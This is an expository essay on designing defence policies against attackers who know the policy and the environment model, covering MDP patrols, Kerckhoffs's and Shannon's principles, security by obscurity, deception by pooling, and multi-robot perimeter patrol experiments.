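# Defending a decision policy against an attacker who knows the policy and the environment model

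## What the attacker is assumed to know, and why designers assume it

A defence policy is a rule for choosing protective actions, such as where to send a patrol next, which cars to stop at a checkpoint, or which machine on a network to inspect. Engineers often compute this rule from a mathematical model of the system they are protecting. A common model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which describes sequential decisions using states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. An attacker who learns the rule, or the model behind it, can predict the defence and plan around it.

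Researchers who study these defences often assume that the attacker knows the policy and the environment model, then work out what protection remains. The assumption comes from cryptography, where designers have long supposed that the enemy has a copy of the cipher machine. It fits patrols and controllers less well. A patrol usually has to be visible to be effective, and a defence designed for the best-informed attacker may do worse against ordinary attackers than it otherwise could.

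### A patrol with two rooms

*Covert Adversarial Actuators in Finite MDPs* (Santi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines an MDP as a tuple $(S, A, T, r, \mu)$. $S$ is the set of states and $A$ is the set of actions. $T(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, $r(s,a)$ is the reward for doing so, and $\mu$ is the distribution of the starting state. The transition probabilities and rewards together are called the MDP parameters, or the environment model. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a\mid s)$ of each action in each state, and an optimal policy has the highest expected reward.

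For example, a robot guards a warehouse with a north room and a south room. The state is the room the robot is in. At each step the robot can stay or try to cross to the other room, and because the door between them sometimes jams, an attempt to cross succeeds with probability 0.9. A step spent watching the north room, where the valuable stock is, earns 3. A step watching the south room earns 1, and a step spent on crossing earns nothing. After each step the shift ends with probability 0.1, so the average shift is ten steps long.

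A robot that stays in the north room earns 3 × 10 = 30 over an average shift. For a robot that starts in the south room and tries to cross, the value $V$ satisfies $V = 0.9\,(0.9 \times 30 + 0.1\,V)$, because the shift continues with probability 0.9 and the door then opens with probability 0.9 or jams with probability 0.1. That gives $V \approx 26.7$, compared with 10 for staying in the south room all shift. So the optimal policy is to stay in the north room and to cross from the south room, and no other policy does as well from both starting points.

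The owner might keep this policy secret. It would do little good, because an intruder who has the parameters can do the same arithmetic. In 2006 Paruchuri, Tambe and colleagues, in *Security in Multiagent Systems by Policy Randomization*, gave the general form of the calculation as a linear program. Let $x(s,a)$ be the expected number of times the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$, $p(s,a,j)$ the probability of moving from $s$ to $j$, and $\alpha_j$ the number of times the process starts in $j$. Then solve

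$$\max_{x \ge 0} \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,x(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_a x(j,a) - \sum_{s,a} p(s,a,j)\,x(s,a) = \alpha_j \ \text{ for every } j.$$

The constraint requires that visits to a room, minus arrivals from earlier steps, equal starts there. Dividing each $x(s,a)$ by the total for its state gives the optimal policy, which is deterministic, with every probability either 0 or 1. For a robot that starts in the south room, the solution gives about 1.1 steps there and 8.9 in the north room. Every quantity in the program comes from the environment model, so an attacker who has the model can compute the policy and predict that the south room will soon be empty.

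The intruder needs only a rough idea of where the good stock is, because the same policy is optimal in this warehouse whenever a step in the north room is worth at least an eighth more than one in the south room.

The owner can avoid this only by giving up the unique optimum or hiding something besides the policy. If several policies tie for best, the intruder cannot calculate which one the owner chose. If the owner does not reveal what the stock is worth, the intruder may solve the wrong problem. If the robot randomises on purpose, the intruder may work out the probabilities but still does not know which action the robot will select on a given occasion.

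### What there is to know

Published threat models differ in what the attacker is assumed to know about the system. Santi and colleagues study an adversary who has taken over an actuator, the component that carries out a controller's commands. This adversary knows the transition probabilities, the reward function and the controller's policy, and sees the current state at every step.

*Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems* (2026), which deals with false sensor data in control systems, gives a fuller list and calls its attacker "omniscient". The attacker knows the system's dynamics, the feedback controller and the threshold at which the anomaly detector raises an alarm. It can therefore run a private copy of the control loop to work out what normal behaviour looks like, and use the threshold to keep each falsification small enough to avoid an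 alarm. However, it knows only the sets within which the random disturbances fall, not the disturbances themselves.

*Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems* (2025) assumes an attacker who knows the system's parameters, the observations and the detection algorithm, but not the control policy. How much this gap in the attacker's knowledge protects the system depends on how the designers chose the policy. If they minimised a standard cost function, an attacker who can guess that function can compute the policy from the parameters, as the intruder did in the warehouse.

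The attacker's knowledge of the state is easy to overlook because the state changes from moment to moment. Paruchuri and colleagues explicitly assume that the attacker knows both the state and the policy. They say the attacker could learn a drone's state by eavesdropping on its sensors, modeling what those sensors probably report, or standing nearby with similar ones, and could learn the policy through repeated observation or espionage. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026) varies how much the attacker sees of the defender's latest moves. In one scenario, an intruder already inside a network sees the defender's deployment before acting. In another, the defender uses the intruder's partial view to shape what the intruder believes.

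Attackers also differ in which random draws they know. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026) considers a team in which an attacker secretly controls some members. The team announces a joint action, and the attacker may then replace the parts that belong to its own members. This attacker knows the current draw of the team's policy but must act before the environment draws the reward and the next state. The paper also considers a weaker coalition that does not see the team's current plan. A fully informed attacker, in the usual sense, is closer to the weaker coalition because it knows the policy and the MDP parameters but not the outcomes of future draws.

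### Why a guarantee against the informed attacker covers the others

The formal case for assuming a well-informed attacker is short. Fix a defence $\pi$. Let $\sigma$ be an attack strategy, a rule that turns whatever the attacker observes into moves, and let $U(\pi,\sigma)$ be the defender's expected reward. An attacker with information $I$ can use only strategies that depend on $I$; call that set $\Sigma_I$. Now let $J$ contain everything in $I$ and something more. An attacker who has $J$ can always ignore the addition, so every old strategy is still available. Hence $\Sigma_I \subseteq \Sigma_J$, and

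$$\min_{\sigma \in \Sigma_J} U(\pi,\sigma) \;\le\; \min_{\sigma \in \Sigma_I} U(\pi,\sigma).$$

Enlarging a set can only lower its minimum or leave it unchanged. If the defender computes the minimum for the best-informed attacker in the model, the result is a worst-case guarantee. The policy will perform at least that well whatever this attacker does, and also against any attacker with the same powers but less knowledge.

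An attacker who doesn't know a fixed fact, such as the policy itself, is less likely to choose the best reply to the policy but can still choose it by luck. The guarantee holds even if the attacker guesses correctly.

Game theorists have related results for zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. These results allow both sides to readjust after the information changes. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (2020) proves that, in the class of games it studies, extra information never hurts the player who receives it. *Value-Based Distance Between Information Structures* (2021) credits Peski (2008) with the result that a player is better off when the opponent's information gets worse. Outside zero-sum games, a player can instead benefit when the opponent learns more. For example, a burglar who learns that a house has a large dog goes elsewhere, which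 benefits the owner. The inequality above still holds in that example because it takes the minimum over everything the attacker could do, regardless of what the attacker wants.

The guarantee carries over to weaker attackers, but the claim to be the best possible defence does not. Suppose that the warehouse robot now picks one room for the whole night and that an intruder picks one room to rob. Robbing the north room while the robot is elsewhere costs the owner 3, robbing the south room costs 1, and a room with the robot in it is safe. The owner's expected loss is then:

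| What the intruder knows | Robot always in the north room | Robot in the north room with probability 3/4 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the robot is tonight | 1 | 1.5 |
| The probabilities only | 1 | 0.75 |
| Nothing (the intruder tosses a coin) | 0.5 | 0.75 |

In each column, the loss never rises as the intruder's knowledge shrinks, as the inequality requires. But which column is better depends on what the intruder knows. Against an intruder who can look through the window, the robot should always guard the north room, which limits the loss to 1 against all three intruders. If the owner could be sure that the intruder knows only the probabilities, it would be better to randomise and lose 0.75. Researchers have measured how much this kind of caution reduces the performance of patrol robots.

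The top row also shows why it matters whether the attacker sees the random draw. Randomising does not help against an attacker who sees the outcome before acting. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* proves a similar result for its insider attacker, against whom a deterministic policy achieves the best worst-case value.

Paruchuri and colleagues tested in simulation whether a defence designed for a fully informed attacker also works against a less informed one. They gave the attacker a copy of a drone's randomised policy with the wrong probabilities for two actions in each state, then counted the yes-or-no questions it needed to identify the drone's action. Averaged over ten randomly generated MDPs, the attacker needed at least as many questions as it did with a correct copy. The experiment measured guessing effort rather than harm done,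 so it supports the argument only as far as guessing effort is concerned.

A more serious limit is that the proof covers only attackers "with the same powers". It varies what the attacker knows but not what the attacker can do. Santi and colleagues' adversary changes the commands that an actuator carries out but cannot falsify the states that the controller sees. The attacker in *Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems* corrupts the sensor readings but does not tamper with the actuators. A guarantee against one of these attackers does not cover the other, however much the attacker is assumed to know. The warehouse figures likewise do not cover an intruder who disconnects the robot's power.

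### Kerckhoffs, Shannon and open design

The proof shows that it is safe to assume a well-informed attacker, but not whether that assumption is realistic. The classic arguments on that question come from people who had seen secrets leak.

In January 1883 Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire*, set out six requirements for a cipher that an army could use over a long period. The second, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not need secrecy and must do no harm if the enemy captures it. By "secrecy" he meant secrecy of the material part of the system, the tables, code dictionaries and machines, and not of the key. He reasoned that if many people carry the same secret apparatus, any engagement in which one of them takes part may expose it, even without treachery. An army with a secret system therefore has to restrict it to a few senior commanders, which defeats much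 of its purpose.

Kerckhoffs also complained that French scholars and teachers were recommending ciphers for war that an experienced codebreaker could solve in under an hour. He blamed their overconfidence mainly on neglect. The study of ciphers had lapsed once the state closed its letter-opening offices and the post became secure, and there was no serious work on codebreaking. He reports that during the Russo-Turkish war, a coded dispatch reached the war ministry on a Sunday when the head of the cipher office was away. The minister asked his son, an officer, to try it without the key, and the son deciphered it in a few hours. Kerckhoffs wanted the ministry to accept only a method that its military schools could teach openly and that neighbouring countries were welcome to copy.

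The third requirement says that the correspondents must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it at will. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, a preface to a reprint of the English translation, argue that people often forget the clause about changing the key and how it works with the second requirement. This matters because publishing everything except the key helps only if the key is easy to replace. But when some officers argued that a weak cipher would do as long as the key could be changed, Kerckhoffs answered that nobody should count on this advantage in a long campaign.

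The part of a defence policy closest to a cryptographic key is the random draw, because it is small, generated by chance, and easy to replace. A warehouse's floor plan has none of these properties. In control systems, a secret random signal added to the commands can serve the same purpose.

In 1949, Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* turned the principle into a mathematical assumption. It defines a secrecy system as a family of transformations, each with a probability, and assumes that the enemy knows both the family and the probabilities. The legitimate receiver's only advantage is knowing which transformation, or key, the sender picked. Shannon pointed out that a system with only one possible key has no secrecy, because the enemy can apply the inverse transformation. A deterministic policy has the same weakness. The keys the sender might have picked matter to the enemy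 as much as the actual key, just as the rooms where the robot might have been matter in a randomised patrol.

Shannon expected the objection that real codebreakers often do not know the system, and he gave two answers. First, uncertainty about the system can count as part of the key. If the enemy is unsure which of three types of cipher is in use, the analyst can treat the type as the first component of the key and give each type a probability. Second, he called the assumption that the enemy knows the system "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", since any system will be found out eventually. He compared it with game theory, where the analyst assumes that the opponent finds out the player's strategy.

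The first answer lets a designer count a hidden design as a secret, but hiding which of three equally likely designs is in use provides only as much secrecy as a key with three possible values. It also assumes that the enemy has sensible probabilities for the possible designs. Shannon admitted that this may not hold for an entirely new system, and in that case he relied on the second answer.

Computer security adopted the idea in 1975, when Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder named it "open design" in a tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (one page is reproduced in Levchenko's university course material, *Principles*, 2017). They argued that protection should depend on keys or passwords rather than on attackers' ignorance, because keys and passwords are easier to protect. They gave three further reasons, none of which requires game theory. Many reviewers can examine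 an open mechanism without endangering it, a sceptical user can check it before relying on it, and nobody can realistically keep a widely distributed system secret. According to *Security Design Principles* (2012), the list of principles that includes open design grew out of Saltzer's 1974 article about Multics, an early time-sharing computer system.

Current work gives nearly the same reasons. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) assumes that attackers know the details of the detector they are trying to fool. It argues that the code of many detectors is public, that attackers can infer or steal the rest, and that under Kerckhoffs's principle detectors should be tested against such attackers anyway.

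### Obscurity as an added layer

These arguments don't settle whether a defender should publish the design. The proof requires only that the defender plan as if the attacker knew it, which the defender can do while keeping it secret. Kerckhoffs went further and wanted the method taught in classrooms.

The best argument for keeping the policy secret starts from the table above. The robot that always guards the north room loses 1 a night to an informed intruder and 0.5 to one who is guessing. Secrecy therefore saves 0.5 a night, and if it has no drawbacks there is no reason to refuse it. Saltzer and Schroeder recorded a version of this view in a footnote, where they conceded that open design did not have universal support, especially among people used to military security. Some of those people accepted that a mechanism must not depend on secrecy but still wanted to keep the design secret, because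 that makes breaking in harder and especially raises the risk of getting caught, since an attacker who has to probe for the layout is easier to notice.

Keeping a system's design secret can also delay an attacker. *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, a wiki article, gives the example of the German Enigma machine, where British codebreakers were held up because they didn't know how the keyboard was wired to the rotors, which was not part of the key. The article still advises against relying on such secrets, and the example supports that advice, since the British did break Enigma.

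Designers assume the attacker knows the design partly because it can be copied without the owner noticing, and the owner may then go on trusting it. Kerckhoffs mentions a Spaniard who, during Napoleon's war in Spain, stole the cipher of the French commander Suchet and used it to help his compatriots retake two towns. In the warehouse example, the owner may randomise because the intruder supposedly cannot see in. If the wall has a hole that nobody has noticed, that owner is losing 1.5 a night while believing the figure to be 0.75, and would have been better off with the cautious policy.

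Secrecy also keeps out friendly reviewers. The designers of TETRA, a radio standard that many police forces use, kept its encryption algorithms confidential. In August 2023 the security firm Midnight Blue presented a break of the system after what the presentation's title called "decades in the shadows". Such cases suggest that secrecy harms security, but they probably exaggerate the harm, because nobody hears about the secret designs that were never broken. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (2026) applies game theory to the same question and, judging by its title, argues against relying on secrecy.

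Much of the disagreement goes away once the defender computes the guarantee on the assumption that the attacker already knows the design. Hiding the design can then only improve on that guarantee. Whether openness brings in more people who repair flaws than people who exploit them remains an empirical question, and the answer surely differs between a cipher that thousands of specialists will read and the patrol schedule of one warehouse. It is also hard to estimate how long a given secret will delay an attacker. Saltzer and Schroeder discussed the "work factor", the effort needed to break a mechanism compared with the attacker's resources, and warned that for many computer mechanisms nobody can calculate it directly.

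### Misleading and pooling

Some rules let a defender hide something even when the rule itself is public. Suppose the warehouse owner moves the valuable stock around and leaves it in the north room on 70 percent of nights. The intruder cannot see the stock but can see where the robot parks in the evening, and breaks in at dawn, when the robot has gone to recharge.

One trick is to park the robot beside the empty room, so that an intruder who assumes robots guard valuables will rob the wrong room. This kind of deception, called misleading, works only while the other side has a false belief about how the deceiver behaves. Once the intruder learns the rule, the trick does harm, because the robot's position reveals every night that the stock is in the other room.

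The alternative is pooling, which means behaving identically in several different situations. The robot parks in the north room every evening wherever the stock is. Bayes' rule gives the difference between the two. Write $N$ and $S$ for stock in the north and in the south, and $b$ for the behaviour that the intruder observes. Then

$$\frac{P(N\mid b)}{P(S\mid b)} = \frac{P(b\mid N)}{P(b\mid S)} \times \frac{P(N)}{P(S)}.$$

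After observing the behaviour, the intruder updates the odds between the two situations by multiplying them by the ratio of the behaviour's probabilities in each. An intruder who knows the rule knows this ratio. If each situation has its own behaviour, the ratio is zero or infinite, and the behaviour reveals the situation. When both situations produce the same behaviour, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 7 to 3, so publishing the rule doesn't help the intruder tell them apart.

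Pooling does not take away what the intruder already knew, though. At 7 to 3, the intruder goes to the north room and is right on seven nights out of ten. The owner can lower that rate only by changing how often the stock is in each room, not by changing the robot's behaviour.

Shannon's perfect secrecy is the strongest form of the same idea. A cipher is perfectly secret if intercepting the encrypted message leaves the probabilities of the possible messages unchanged. Shannon showed that, with a finite number of messages, this requires at least as many keys as messages. Ciphers with fewer keys hide the message only partly. In a simple substitution cipher, where each letter is always replaced by the same other letter, the interceptor learns the pattern of repeated letters, but the relative probabilities of the messages with that pattern don't change. Shannon called such a group of messages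 a residue class.

Attackers can also hide information from an agent that knows their method. In *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), an attacker shows a learning agent false transition probabilities for the environment. Even if the agent knows how the attack works, it is left with a probability distribution over the true values and cannot tell which are correct.

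Partial pooling hides less as observations accumulate. Shannon estimated that about thirty letters of an English message in simple substitution are enough to leave one plausible reading. Suppose the warehouse robot parks beside the stock with probability 0.6 and in the other room with probability 0.4. Seeing it in the north room one evening multiplies the intruder's odds that the stock is there by 1.5, which raises the probability from 70 to only about 78 percent. But if the stock stays put for a hundred nights and the robot parks in the north room on sixty of them, the odds are multiplied by $1.5^{60-40}$, or roughly 3,300, so odds of 7 to 3 become more than 7,000 to 1.

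## What it costs patrol robots to plan for a fully informed intruder

Many patrol games still assume that the attacker knows the defenders' strategy, according to *Multi-Defender Single-Attacker Perimeter Defense Game on a Cylinder* (2026). For robots guarding a perimeter, researchers have worked out the best patrol against such an attacker and against one who knows nothing, and have tested both on people. The comparison measures how much effectiveness the robots lose by planning for a fully informed attacker, and the loss is large.

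### A fence, four robots and twenty seconds

Agmon, Kaminka and Kraus (2014), in *Multi-Robot Adversarial Patrolling*, give the example of four robots guarding a closed fence 100 metres long. The robots stay 25 metres apart and all move in the same direction at one metre per second, so a robot passes each point every 25 seconds. No other arrangement visits the least-visited point more often. But an intruder who knows the routine and needs 20 seconds to get through the fence can start just after one robot passes and be gone five seconds before the next arrives.

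The remedy is to have the robots turn round at random. The perimeter is a ring of segments, and a robot takes one time step to cross and check each segment. Neighbouring robots have $d$ empty segments between them. An intruder must spend $t$ time steps in one segment to break in, and the robots catch the intruder if any of them enters that segment in time. At each step the robots go straight on with probability $p$ or turn round with probability $1-p$. Turning takes $\tau$ time steps, during which they stay in place ($\tau = 1$ in the examples below).

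All the robots turn at the same moment, which keeps the gaps between them equal. They can do this without communicating if they all use the same seed for a random number generator. The seed must then stay secret, like the key in Kerckhoffs's principle, because an intruder who copies it can predict every turn.

Randomness matters only when $t$ is between about half of $d$ and $d$. If $t$ is at least $d$, robots that never turn catch every intruder. If $t$ is less than about half of $d$, some segment is always out of every robot's reach.

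In between, let $D_i(p)$ be the probability that some robot reaches segment $i$ within $t$ steps. A fully informed intruder knows $p$, sees where the robots are and which way they face, and picks the segment with the lowest $D_i$. The MaxiMin patrol therefore uses the value

$$p^* = \arg\max_p \, \min_i D_i(p).$$

To find the best $p$, Agmon and colleagues model a robot's movement as a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the present one. Each segment has two states, one for each direction of travel. Following the chain for $t$ steps gives every $D_i$ as a polynomial in $p$. The best $p$ makes the smallest $D_i$ as large as possible. This happens either where two of the polynomial curves cross or at the peak of the lowest curve, so a computer has only a limited number of points to check.

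Take a gap of 12 empty segments and a break-in time of 11. The weak spot is segment 12, just behind the next robot. The robot coming up from the other end of the gap needs 12 steps to get there, one too many, so only the robot that has just left can catch the intruder, and only by turning back. If that robot goes $j$ steps further before it turns, it spends one step turning and $j+1$ steps returning. It arrives in time if $j$ is 4 or less, and the probability of a return with a single turn is

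$$(1-p)\,(p + p^3 + p^5 + p^7 + p^9).$$

This is zero for robots that never turn ($p = 1$). With $p = 0.82$, roughly the MaxiMin value for this layout, it is 0.39, and returns with three or more turns bring the total to about 0.43.

MaxiMin is the best worst-case patrol only among patrols that use the same $p$ everywhere. That restriction is natural on a ring, where all segments are alike, but on an open fence it rules out much better patrols. *Adversarial Fence Patrolling* (Oshrat, Agmon and Kraus, 2020) raised worst-case detection from 30.3 to 50 percent on a fence of seven segments, with a break-in time of eight, by letting the turning probability vary along the fence. Some of the loss in detection that seems to come from planning for a fully informed intruder may therefore come from using the same $p$ everywhere.

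### The best patrol against an intruder who guesses

Agmon, Sadov and colleagues (2008) asked in *The Impact of Adversarial Knowledge on Adversarial Planning in Perimeter Patrol* whether MaxiMin is also a good patrol when the intruder is not fully informed. They first considered an intruder who knows nothing and picks a segment at random. The best patrol against this intruder never turns around.

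They call the result surprising and prove it by induction on the number of turns, but it can also be explained by counting segments. If the intruder picks a segment at random, the chance of detection is the number of different segments the robots visit in $t$ steps, divided by the total number of segments. A robot that goes straight on visits a new segment at every step. A robot that turns spends at least one step turning and then walks back over segments it has already visited, so every turn lowers the count.

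For the layout with 12 segments and a break-in time of 11, they report these detection probabilities:

| | Robots never turn | MaxiMin |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the 12 segments | 0.9166 | 0.575 |
| Weakest segment | 0 | 0.4287 |

Protecting the weakest segment thus costs about 34 percentage points of detection against an intruder who guesses. Whether that is worth paying depends on who is likely to turn up. Suppose that the intruder is fully informed with probability $q$ and otherwise picks at random. MaxiMin is the better patrol when

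$$0.4287\,q + 0.575\,(1-q) \;>\; 0.9166\,(1-q),$$

which means when $q$ exceeds $0.3416/0.7703$, or about 0.44. At that point both patrols catch about half of all intruders. An owner who puts the odds of an informed intruder at 40 percent should choose the patrol that anyone could predict, if the aim is to catch as many as possible.

The practical argument for MaxiMin is that few owners can estimate $q$ that well. Its detection rate of 0.43 doesn't depend on such an estimate, while the fixed patrol's can drop to zero once an intruder works out the routine.

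Knowing the routine doesn't help an intruder who can't see where the robots are, though, because every segment of a ring then looks the same. *Robust Patrol in a Dispersed Environment* (Mellor, Glazebrook and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who may know the patroller's policy but never knows its current location. The paper concentrates on fixed cycles that the patroller repeats indefinitely. For the special case of instant travel between sites, it proves that the patroller should divide its effort in constant proportions, with no randomness, and give more to sites where searches take longer to find someone. For sites that an attacker can't watch from outside, such as rooms inside a building, hiding the patroller's position may sacrifice less performance than randomising its route.

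### Sixty-eight students as intruders

Real intruders are neither fully informed nor entirely random, so Agmon, Sadov and colleagues had 68 computer science students play the intruder in an online game. Four simulated robots circled a pot of treasure, and the students clicked on the segment where they thought they could get through. The screen showed the distance between the robots and the time a break-in would take.

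In the first of the game's three stages, the students saw only a still picture showing where the robots were and which way they faced. In the second, they watched the patrol for five seconds before choosing, and didn't learn whether they had succeeded. In the third, they had three minutes to make as many attempts as they liked, and saw the result of each.

Besides MaxiMin and the patrol that never turns, the researchers tested a compromise called Combine, meant for intruders with partial knowledge. It chooses the $p$ that maximises

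$$w \times (\text{average detection}) + (1-w) \times (1 - \text{standard deviation of detection across segments}),$$

where the weight $w$ sets how much the average counts against evenness. The students faced six layouts, with these probabilities of going straight on:

| Empty segments between robots ($d$) | Break-in time ($t$) | Combine | MaxiMin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| 8 | 5 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
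| 8 | 6 | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| 12 | 9 | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| 12 | 11 | 1 | 0.82 |
| 16 | 15 | 1 | 0.85 |

In the first stage, the fixed patrol, which never turns, did best by a statistically significant margin. The researchers replayed each student's choice against all three patrols, so the comparison is fair. The students did not choose at random. Most went for the middle of the gap, and in the layout with 12 segments and a break-in time of 11, 28 percent chose the last segment, the only safe one, compared with about 8 percent expected from random guessing. If the students had been a mixture of fully informed intruders and pure guessers, about 21 percent of them would have been informed. MaxiMin does better than the fixed patrol in this layout only when the informed share reaches 44 percent, so the fixed patrol's win is what we would expect.

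After five seconds of viewing, the three patrols had similar average detection rates. Agmon and colleagues judged Combine the best in this stage because its worst result was much better than the fixed patrol's and its best result was much better than MaxiMin's. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the winners of the other two stages.

MaxiMin had the highest detection rate in the third stage, significantly higher than Combine's. The two layouts where Combine never turns show why. The robots there caught at least 30 percent of attempts over the full three minutes, but only about 20 percent after the first 30 seconds. By then the students had learned enough from trial and error to pick the one safe segment about four times out of five. The same patrols would catch more than 90 percent of intruders who chose at random.

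The same two layouts expose a flaw in Combine. The standard deviation of detection is only 0.28 when robots leave one segment in 12 unguarded, compared with 0.48 when they leave three in eight unguarded. The formula therefore counts a single unguarded segment as minor unevenness, even though an observant intruder needs only one.

The third stage didn't separately test the patrol that never turns, partly because Combine already matched it in two layouts and partly because the researchers expected the students to work it out at once and get bored. So the 20 percent figure comes from two layouts, each with just one safe segment. The students also faced no penalty for failed attempts, whereas a burglar caught on the first try doesn't go on to learn the schedule. However, a burglar can watch for weeks. The players were students at a screen, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly someone outside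 a real fence would learn.

### How much an intruder learns by watching

In a follow-up, *Adversarial Uncertainty in Multi-Robot Patrol* (2009), Agmon, Kraus and colleagues studied intruders who know roughly, but not exactly, where the weak spots are. They first assumed that the intruder misjudges $p$ by some margin. This didn't work because average detection always rises with $p$, so the calculation gives no best value.

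The researchers next supposed that the intruder picks at random among the $v$ weakest segments, so a larger $v$ means a less informed intruder. They called the resulting patrol v-Min. It is the same as MaxiMin when $v = 1$, and it never turns when $v$ covers the whole gap. In a variant, v-Neighbor, the intruder picks from a run of $v$ adjacent segments around the weakest one.

In a test of these patrols, 71 students watched for 60 seconds and then each chose one segment to break into, without feedback. With eight segments and a break-in time of six, v-Min with $v = 3$ did best, significantly better than MaxiMin but not v-Neighbor with the same $v$. The robots go straight on with probability 0.93 under v-Min and 0.70 under MaxiMin. Only 29 percent of the students chose MaxiMin's weakest segment, where the detection rate was 24 percent; it averaged 49 percent in the other segments. Against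 v-Min, about half the students chose one of the three weakest segments, where detection averaged 34 percent; it averaged 83 percent in the other five. These figures give overall detection rates of roughly 42 percent for MaxiMin and 58 percent for v-Min.

However, worst-case detection, at the weakest segment, fell from 24 to 11 percent. By the earlier calculation with these numbers, MaxiMin becomes the better of the two once the chance of a fully informed intruder passes about 0.59. In a second layout, with 16 segments and a break-in time of nine, the patrol designed for the most ignorant intruder ($v = 9$) again caught the most intruders, but the differences were not statistically significant.

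The two student experiments seem to give conflicting results about how fast people learn. In preliminary trials for the 2009 study, Agmon and colleagues found that students learned nothing useful from watching for 5 or 30 seconds and chose arbitrarily. In 2008, 30 seconds had been enough for students to learn to defeat a patrol. This is probably because the 2008 students made attempts and saw the results, against robots that never turned, while the later students only watched robots that turned at random. If so, feedback and regular movement matter more than time. The preliminary trials also cast further doubt on the 2008 result for Combine, which depended on what students learned in five seconds.

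In *Time-Constrained Intelligent Adversaries for Automation Vulnerability Testing*, Ward, Bott and colleagues (2025) built a software intruder that starts each trial knowing nothing about the patrol strategy. It sees every robot's position and trains a small neural network to predict which places will stay unvisited long enough for a break-in. It watches for at least half of the available time, then attacks once. The researchers tested it on recordings of teams of 1 to 12 simulated robots on three maps. It succeeded 60 percent of the time when it had five minutes and 76 percent when it had an hour. An intruder that attacked at a random time and place succeeded about 53 percent of the time, however long it had.

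Ward and colleagues also included a "full-knowledge" intruder as a theoretical baseline, and it succeeded 94 to 97 percent of the time. This intruder foresees even the robots' random draws, which they say no real intruder could do, so its success rate is little evidence of how dangerous it is to publish a policy.

Of the four patrol strategies tested, sending robots to randomly chosen neighbouring places did worst against the learning intruder, which succeeded 74 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent against robots that bid in auctions for the next place to visit. The random robots sometimes left large areas empty for long periods, and the intruder learned to recognise when this was happening. Like turning round, moving unpredictably means that robots cover less ground. But nobody had tuned the random patrol to protect its weakest point, as MaxiMin does, so the result is stronger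 evidence against untuned randomness than against randomness in general.

Ward and colleagues then recorded three real robots patrolling an office at random and tested the same intruders on the recordings. When the intruders had 20 minutes and needed 90 seconds to break in, the learning intruder succeeded in 84 percent of trials and the random one in 72 percent. The researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions from only 25 recordings.

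### Fake robots and hidden memory

A defender can also try to change what the intruder believes about the patrol. *On the Power and Limitations of Deception in Multi-Robot Adversarial Patrolling* (Talmor and Agmon, 2017) studies two ways of making a team look larger than it is.

In the first, the intruder can see only part of the perimeter, and the robots bunch up there. Robots that never turn can't keep this up at a constant speed, because a robot that leaves the visible part takes too long to go round the hidden part and reappear on time. Robots that turn at random can keep it up, because when the hidden robots fall out of position, the team reorders its turns to give them time to recover, while keeping the frequency of turns that an observer would expect. This method can make $k$ robots look like almost $2k$ at most. If the intruder can see a quarter of the perimeter, the formula allows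 ten robots to look like 16. The method is misleading in the strict sense, since an intruder who learns of it also learns that the hidden part has fewer guards than it seems to.

The second way is to add scarecrows, robots that look real but can't detect anything. Talmor and Agmon assume that the intruder doesn't know about them. With $k$ real robots, $k_s$ scarecrows and random turning, the true chance of detection at the spot that looks weakest is the apparent chance multiplied by $k/(k+k_s)$. If four real robots and two scarecrows appear to give a 60 percent chance of detection there, the true chance is 40 percent. Talmor and Agmon point out that scarecrows don't move the weakest spots, so an intruder who found out about them would still attack in the same place. But the intruder would then know the real odds, and might attack where the apparent odds would have deterred it.

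Scarecrows can help even against an intruder who knows that some robots are fake, as long as the intruder can't tell which. Suppose that real robots and scarecrows alternate around the perimeter, none of them ever turns, and a coin toss decides which positions the real ones take. Breaking in takes longer than the time between successive robots but less than the time between successive real ones. An intruder who knows everything except the result of the toss does best to enter just behind a robot. Half the time the next robot is real and catches the intruder; otherwise it is a scarecrow, and the intruder gets through before a real robot arrives. Without scarecrows, the same real robots moving in the same way would never catch a fully informed intruder. The scheme only needs to keep the result of the toss secret, but an accomplice could soon discover it if walking in front of a robot shows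 whether it is real.

Other patrols have information to hide without extra hardware. *Energy as a Concealable State* (Mareddy, 2026) considers a patrol drone whose battery level the attacker can't see but might infer when the drone drifts towards its charging base. The experiments were unfinished at the time of writing. They test whether attackers can exploit this and whether the drone can learn to disguise its recharging.

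In *Deceptive Stochastic Patrolling via Markov Chain Lifting*, John, Díaz-García and colleagues (2026) design a random patrol that hides the patroller's memory. Most random patrols choose the next move from the current location alone. This patrol gives each location several internal states, so the patroller can behave differently depending on how it got there, but an observer sees only the location. They consider an omniscient attacker, one who sees the location but not the internal state, and a "naive" one who assumes there are no internal states. They prove that the naive attacker's estimate of the patrol settles on the wrong model however long the attacker watches.

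In one example, the patrol covers a corridor of four locations. The patrol and the attacker each start at a random location, chosen according to how often the patrol visits it. The best patrol without memory takes 25/6 steps (about 4.2) on average to reach the attacker, and the best patrol with memory takes 47/18 (about 2.6). A naive attacker who has watched the patrol with memory expects it to take about 4.2 steps on average, but it takes about 2.6.

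John and colleagues note that even an attacker who suspects hidden states will generally find them difficult to estimate. In the corridor, though, estimating them is easy. The patrol that achieves 2.6 always walks the full length of the corridor before turning back, so its hidden state is the direction of travel. An attacker who remembers where the patroller was one step ago knows that direction and can predict every later move. The patrol deceives an attacker who uses the wrong model, but against one who uses the right model it is as exposed as the robots that never turn.

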